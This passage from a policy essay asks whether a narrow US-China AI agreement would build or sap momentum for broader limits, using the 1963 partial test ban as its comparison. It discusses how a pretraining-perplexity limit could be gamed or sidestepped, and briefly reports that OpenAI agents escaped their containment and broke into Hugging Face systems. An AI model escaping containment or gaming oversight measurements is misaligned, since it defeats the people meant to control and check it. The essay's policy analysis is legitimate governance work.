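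The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a broader appeal in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government. Even the Geneva experts, whose subject is much narrower, are not due to report until 2028. Some AI company leaders have since proposed their own limits on how capable their systems may become.

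## Whether a narrow AI agreement would build or release pressure for more

The AI agreements Washington and Beijing have made so far restrict almost nothing, so the history of the partial test ban matters mainly for whatever they sign next. Writers on the subject disagree about whether a small agreement would make a larger one easier to reach, and most of them base their arguments on other treaties.

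### Start small, go broad or only talk

Supporters of a small start mainly want working arrangements that a later agreement could use. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that each of the strongest systems for checking nuclear agreements followed a weaker one. For example, American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before they checked long-range ones, which mattered more. Baker recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with legal powers that would let governments close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

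Charlie Andrade's student prize essay for China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), proposes building on the Lima statement about nuclear weapons with a channel for reporting incidents in military command systems that use AI and joint standards for testing dangerous abilities. Andrade thinks the two governments should hurry because only about two dozen organizations now do the most advanced AI work. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think it may be too early for limits and suggest that rivals first share information about their military AI. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also look for steps that would make later AI arms control more likely to succeed.

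Baker's sequence does not prove that the weaker systems produced the stronger ones. In one case, the stronger system followed from the weaker one's failure. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite international inspections, and governments then made the inspections much stricter. The failure of a first AI agreement could likewise lead governments to strengthen it, but that failure might do serious harm.

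Others consider superintelligence itself the danger, and a narrow agreement would leave companies free to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans some research, but people could keep using today's systems. Under *Article IV* of a similar draft treaty, anyone could train a model without oversight if the training used fewer than 10²² computing operations. An international agency would oversee larger runs, and those above 10²⁴ would need a special exemption approved by two-thirds of its executive council.

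The R Street Institute wants the two governments to hold talks but not sign an agreement. It warns that a country that keeps an agreement can fall behind one that leaves or cheats. By the time Japan quit the 1922 naval treaty system in 1934, the other members had spent years designing their fleets around limits Japan no longer observed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, judges the same treaty a relative success.

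Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement. They say China wants one because it intends to cheat, and they would rather deny China advanced chips. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, is less absolute, but thinks an agreement would first require a shared fear like the one the Cuban missile crisis produced. He adds that neither China nor Russia seems ready for serious talks.

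The Soviet Union built a secret germ weapons program despite a convention that nobody could check, but it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries would have noticed. This record does not support the claim that a rival will cheat on every agreement it signs. The case against signing is therefore strongest for rules that neither side can verify.

### Who cites the partial ban

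Few of these authors use the 1963 treaty, and only for limited purposes. Baker includes it among the test bans whose monitoring he reviews. A note to *Article IV* mentions that the superpowers agreed in 1963 to stop some kinds of nuclear test. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, opens with the gap between the three inspections Khrushchev offered and the seven Washington wanted, which comes from the failed talks on a total ban. None of these passages addresses whether a partial treaty weakens the demand for a fuller one.

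Other authors cite different precedents. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher names the NPT, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. He says they show that governments have done similar things before, not that his proposal is normal. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) includes the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which let inspectors from each country watch some of the other's facilities around the clock. Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles.

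*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is general-purpose, developed by private companies, and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The partial ban is useful in this way too, because some of its side effects would probably recur with AI and others might not.

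### A limit on perplexity

The clearest current example of possible displacement is a proposal by OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well its models predict text and suggested that AI companies base shared limits partly on this measure.

Companies train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the training process rewards good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage. If a model reads *N* pieces of text and gives the *i*-th piece a probability *pᵢ* before seeing it, its average loss is *L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*, and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight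 would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum score.

Pachocki proposed that each company promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*. But their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

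Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three drawbacks in this one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his main figures, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. All four models in the table are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's combined measure of capability.

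| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also objected that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Finally, he argued that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

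### How far this resembles underground testing

Making the loss look worse would be like exploding a bomb in a huge cavity to muffle its signal, because both involve doing what the rule restricts and distorting the measurement that would detect it. Moving to reinforcement learning is more like testing underground, because the developer makes progress by a method the rule doesn't restrict.

In both cases, before anyone agreed on a limit, developers had begun shifting to work it would not cover. The United States already conducted most of its tests underground in 1962. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity adopted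 in 2023 might have barely slowed the company. Pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would restrict more now.

The comparison fails in several ways. Underground tests were safer for the public than the tests they replaced, and even a critic like Feld called the partial ban an ecological blessing. By contrast, a limit on perplexity would push companies toward the more dangerous method if Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning.

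Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, whereas underground testing in Nevada was a separate alternative to testing in the atmosphere. A limit on pretraining would therefore restrict the models that companies have to work with. Nobody has established how far reinforcement learning could improve a model of fixed perplexity, but o3 was a large improvement on GPT-4o and came out only eleven months later.

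The people who proposed the perplexity limit also have more freedom to change it than the 1963 negotiators had with their treaty. In 1963, the inspection dispute and the Joint Chiefs kept underground tests out of the treaty. Pachocki suggested using other measurements alongside perplexity, and Kaplan named three: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

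Broader definitions would leave less room for displacement. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around the limit, so they would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but they make exceptions so that companies can still use computing power for safety research. The 1963 treaty similarly banned peaceful explosions along with weapon tests.

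Even a broad treaty could leave room for AI to advance. Finke points out that better data and methods would continue to improve models even under a limit on computing power. That is presumably one reason Scher and colleagues would also ban some research.

### The interests an exemption creates

The safeguards made the exemption for underground tests harder to remove. AI companies already have an interest in an exemption, even without a treaty, because they earn money from whatever a narrow agreement would leave unrestricted. A ban on AI help with biological weapons, for example, would hardly change that.

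An agreement could still strengthen their position if a government won their support with a promise. It might, for example, assure companies that it would accept no limits on ordinary commercial models, or set aside public money for computing centers in return for support for a rule on dangerous uses. Opponents of a later agreement could cite that promise for years, as John Foster cited the safeguards in 1973. Critics of a first AI agreement should therefore examine the promises a government makes at home to get it approved as closely as they examine the text.

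Interests would also grow if an agreement were delayed. Andrade argues that American tariffs and export controls failed because companies already had too many factories, suppliers and customers in China. He thinks AI companies have few such ties so far, and that a rule agreed now would bind them better than the same rule in five years. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) describes a new initiative that similarly aims to shape the technology before "today's choices become tomorrow's constraints."

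Some companies might want stricter rules, as DuPont did once its competitors faced fewer restrictions on CFCs than it did. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", and argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. A company in that position has a reason to support limits on its rivals, and also to choose a measure on which it does well. Governments can have the same problem. Lewis writes that in talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

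### What each side could check

If governments followed the 1963 treaty's example and restricted only what each side could detect from a distance, they would not start with the AI agreements that now look easiest to sign, such as those on nuclear command.

Very large training runs are easier to detect because they require thousands of specialized chips. Baker thinks that, with preparation, governments could check such runs, and that the problems would be no worse than those they overcame in nuclear arms control. Nearly every country has disclosed where its nuclear energy facilities are, for instance, so countries should be able to disclose where their data centers are too. But inspectors would need to check how a company had used its chips without learning its secrets, and Baker wrote in 2023 that methods for doing this still required research.

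Dodge and Hochberg say that computing power, model weights and engineering talent are not open to inspection, and the R Street Institute says that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage. Fujimoto and Benz give an example of the kind of measurement that AI lacks. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can yet show whether an AI system is dangerous.

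These objections are stronger against rules about what a model can do than against rules about chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict chip export controls, which would require the United States to track where chips go. But they are right that chips get past existing controls, and knowing where a chip is does not reveal what somebody is doing with it.

Monitoring an AI agreement may also get harder over time. After 1963, seismologists learned to identify smaller and smaller explosions, but AI researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so smaller training runs become important. Foster made a similar point about nuclear weapons when he said that better testing had made smaller explosions more significant. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released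 in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A treaty with a limit at 10²⁶ would have missed them. *Article IV* sets its main limit a hundred times lower, which might catch them but would also restrict many more companies.

Perplexity would be even harder for outsiders to check. A company calculates it on its own computers, and Mowshowitz notes that the score depends on how a model divides up text and on its training data. He thinks tracking each company's own models over time would still be useful at first. That would help the public see how fast a company was moving, but a rival government would need much better evidence.

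### What keeps AI in public view

The partial ban reduced public pressure by removing fallout. An AI agreement could do the same only if it removed whatever makes people worry about AI.

Finke, citing surveys from 2023 and 2025, writes that the public in the United States and Britain appears to support limits on AI development, but that there is little data from most other countries. Such support reveals little about political pressure. Around 1960, most Americans supported a test ban that also bound the Soviet Union, but almost none named testing as the country's most important problem. Polls on AI limits could miss the same difference if they only measure support. To find out whether an agreement released pressure, pollsters would have to ask people before and after it how much the issue mattered to them.

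AI comes to public attention for many reasons, including worries about jobs and news of fraud and hacking. A database that Finke cites lists 370 harmful incidents involving AI in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

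Most narrow agreements under discussion would remove none of this. Few people have any experience of AI in nuclear command or of AI-designed germs, so banning either would not remove a daily worry. An agreement that prevented escapes and serious cyberattacks could have more effect because it would remove some of the most alarming news, but concern about jobs and fraud would remain. A narrow AI agreement is therefore less likely than the partial test ban was to reduce public concern by removing its cause.

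A narrow AI agreement could still persuade people that their governments had the matter under control. Students for a Democratic Society saw the 1963 treaty that way when it turned to other causes, and a ceremony with the American and Chinese presidents would get far more attention than the details of the agreement. The people most likely to notice the gaps are specialists and AI company employees, 1,134 of whom joined an earlier call in July 2026, according to Constantin. Such a group might lose some members after an agreement, as the anti-testing movement did. Continued public concern might not help the group either, since people worried about their jobs will not necessarily campaign for limits on superintelligence.

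A rule restricting only the models that companies release would come closest to repeating the 1963 treaty's effect of moving nuclear tests underground. Anthropic's published figures include three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. Under such a rule, a company could keep using a model like that for its own research while the public saw only weaker ones. Outside researchers would also have less chance to find its faults.

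### A wait measured in months

The total test ban came 33 years after the partial one and is still not in force. A comparable wait for broader AI limits would probably be far too long. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of improvements in training methods as early as 2027. He wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

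Even the Montreal Protocol, the fastest of the earlier examples, took almost three years to go from a partial reduction to a planned phase-out of CFCs. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A narrow agreement that named particular methods or set a fixed limit on computing power might also be out of date before it took effect.

Delay is an equally serious problem for people who would hold out for a broad agreement. The talks on a total test ban from 1958 to 1963 failed to produce one, and the superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Countries that spent five years negotiating a treaty on superintelligence could easily end up with no agreement while companies built superintelligence.

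Waiting for a better agreement makes sense mainly if a narrow one would use up a rare opportunity. Hatz describes research on the years after the first atomic bombs, when governments seriously considered placing nuclear technology under international control. The idea soon lost support as the Cold War began. A serious AI accident might create a similar opportunity. If governments used it to sign a narrow agreement, they might not get another before the technology had advanced further.

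On the other hand, rapid progress in AI could create new openings for further agreements. Underground tests in 1970 looked to the public much like those in 1965, but new AI models keep bringing new abilities and new incidents, which makes it harder for public concern to fade for a decade. Negotiators can use an opening only if they have a proposal ready, and a narrow agreement could give them the practice and staff to prepare one.

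### Building in a second step

Negotiators could include terms in a narrow agreement to try to prevent a long delay before the next one. None of the available methods is reliable, and each would make the first agreement somewhat harder to reach.

Regular reviews might have helped the test ban, but they did little for the Biological Weapons Convention. For AI, a review every five years would be too slow, and one or two a year might be reasonable. Letting an expert council decide when the rules should change could add pressure, but Finke warns that governments might then refuse to join, because the council could judge the risks differently from them.

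**Expiry.** Finke recommends that a limit on AI training last five years while a new organization works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions for relaxing it, they could extend it for two years or end it. The NPT's 1995 deadline helped produce the total test ban, but only because the nuclear powers badly wanted the treaty extended. In an agreement between two governments, a deadline would strengthen whichever one cared less about keeping the limits. Companies could also prepare to speed up as soon as the limits ended, and Finke expects them to lobby against renewal. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

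Negotiators could instead put the deadline on the exemption. The 1963 treaty, for example, could have allowed underground tests for five years and then banned them unless all three governments agreed to continue. The Joint Chiefs would almost certainly have opposed such a treaty. A government could also withdraw when the exemption ended, though it would have to defend that decision in public. Finke would let members withdraw from an AI agreement on four months' notice so that they could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Four months is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data center.

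A treaty could tighten automatically, by lowering its limit on computing power as training became more efficient, or by extending its rules to reinforcement learning once models reached a certain score. This would suit a fast-moving technology because governments would not have to negotiate each change. By contrast, the limits in Altman and Brockman's proposal would mostly loosen as safeguards improved.

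Any such rule requires a measurement that both sides trust, and Kaplan's objections to perplexity show how hard it is to find one. Josephine Schwab, who studied trigger mechanisms in nuclear agreements since 1963, notes that AI is much harder to inspect physically. Finke points out that if the rule counted incidents, somebody who wanted to keep limits in place could cause some on purpose. The superpowers insisted on a veto over amendments in 1963, and Washington and Beijing would probably be just as reluctant to accept new limits that they had not separately approved.

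**Monitoring that outlasts the first agreement.** Baker's proposal is the most promising of these methods because it does not require governments to settle future limits in advance. If the two countries agreed to report large computing centers and let inspectors test ways of checking them, they could continue both after the first limits ended or failed. The monitoring rules should be in a separate agreement, because rules written into an arms treaty can end with it. Russia suspended its part in New START before that treaty expired, but the network built for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty still operates even though the treaty is not in force.

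The main objections to monitoring are that inspectors might steal secrets and that weak monitoring could give false confidence. International nuclear inspectors at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Inspectors under an AI agreement could likewise watch a country's known data centers while forbidden work went on elsewhere. But if inspectors could tell pretraining from reinforcement learning, even incomplete monitoring could show governments within months whether companies were moving computing power from the first to the second.
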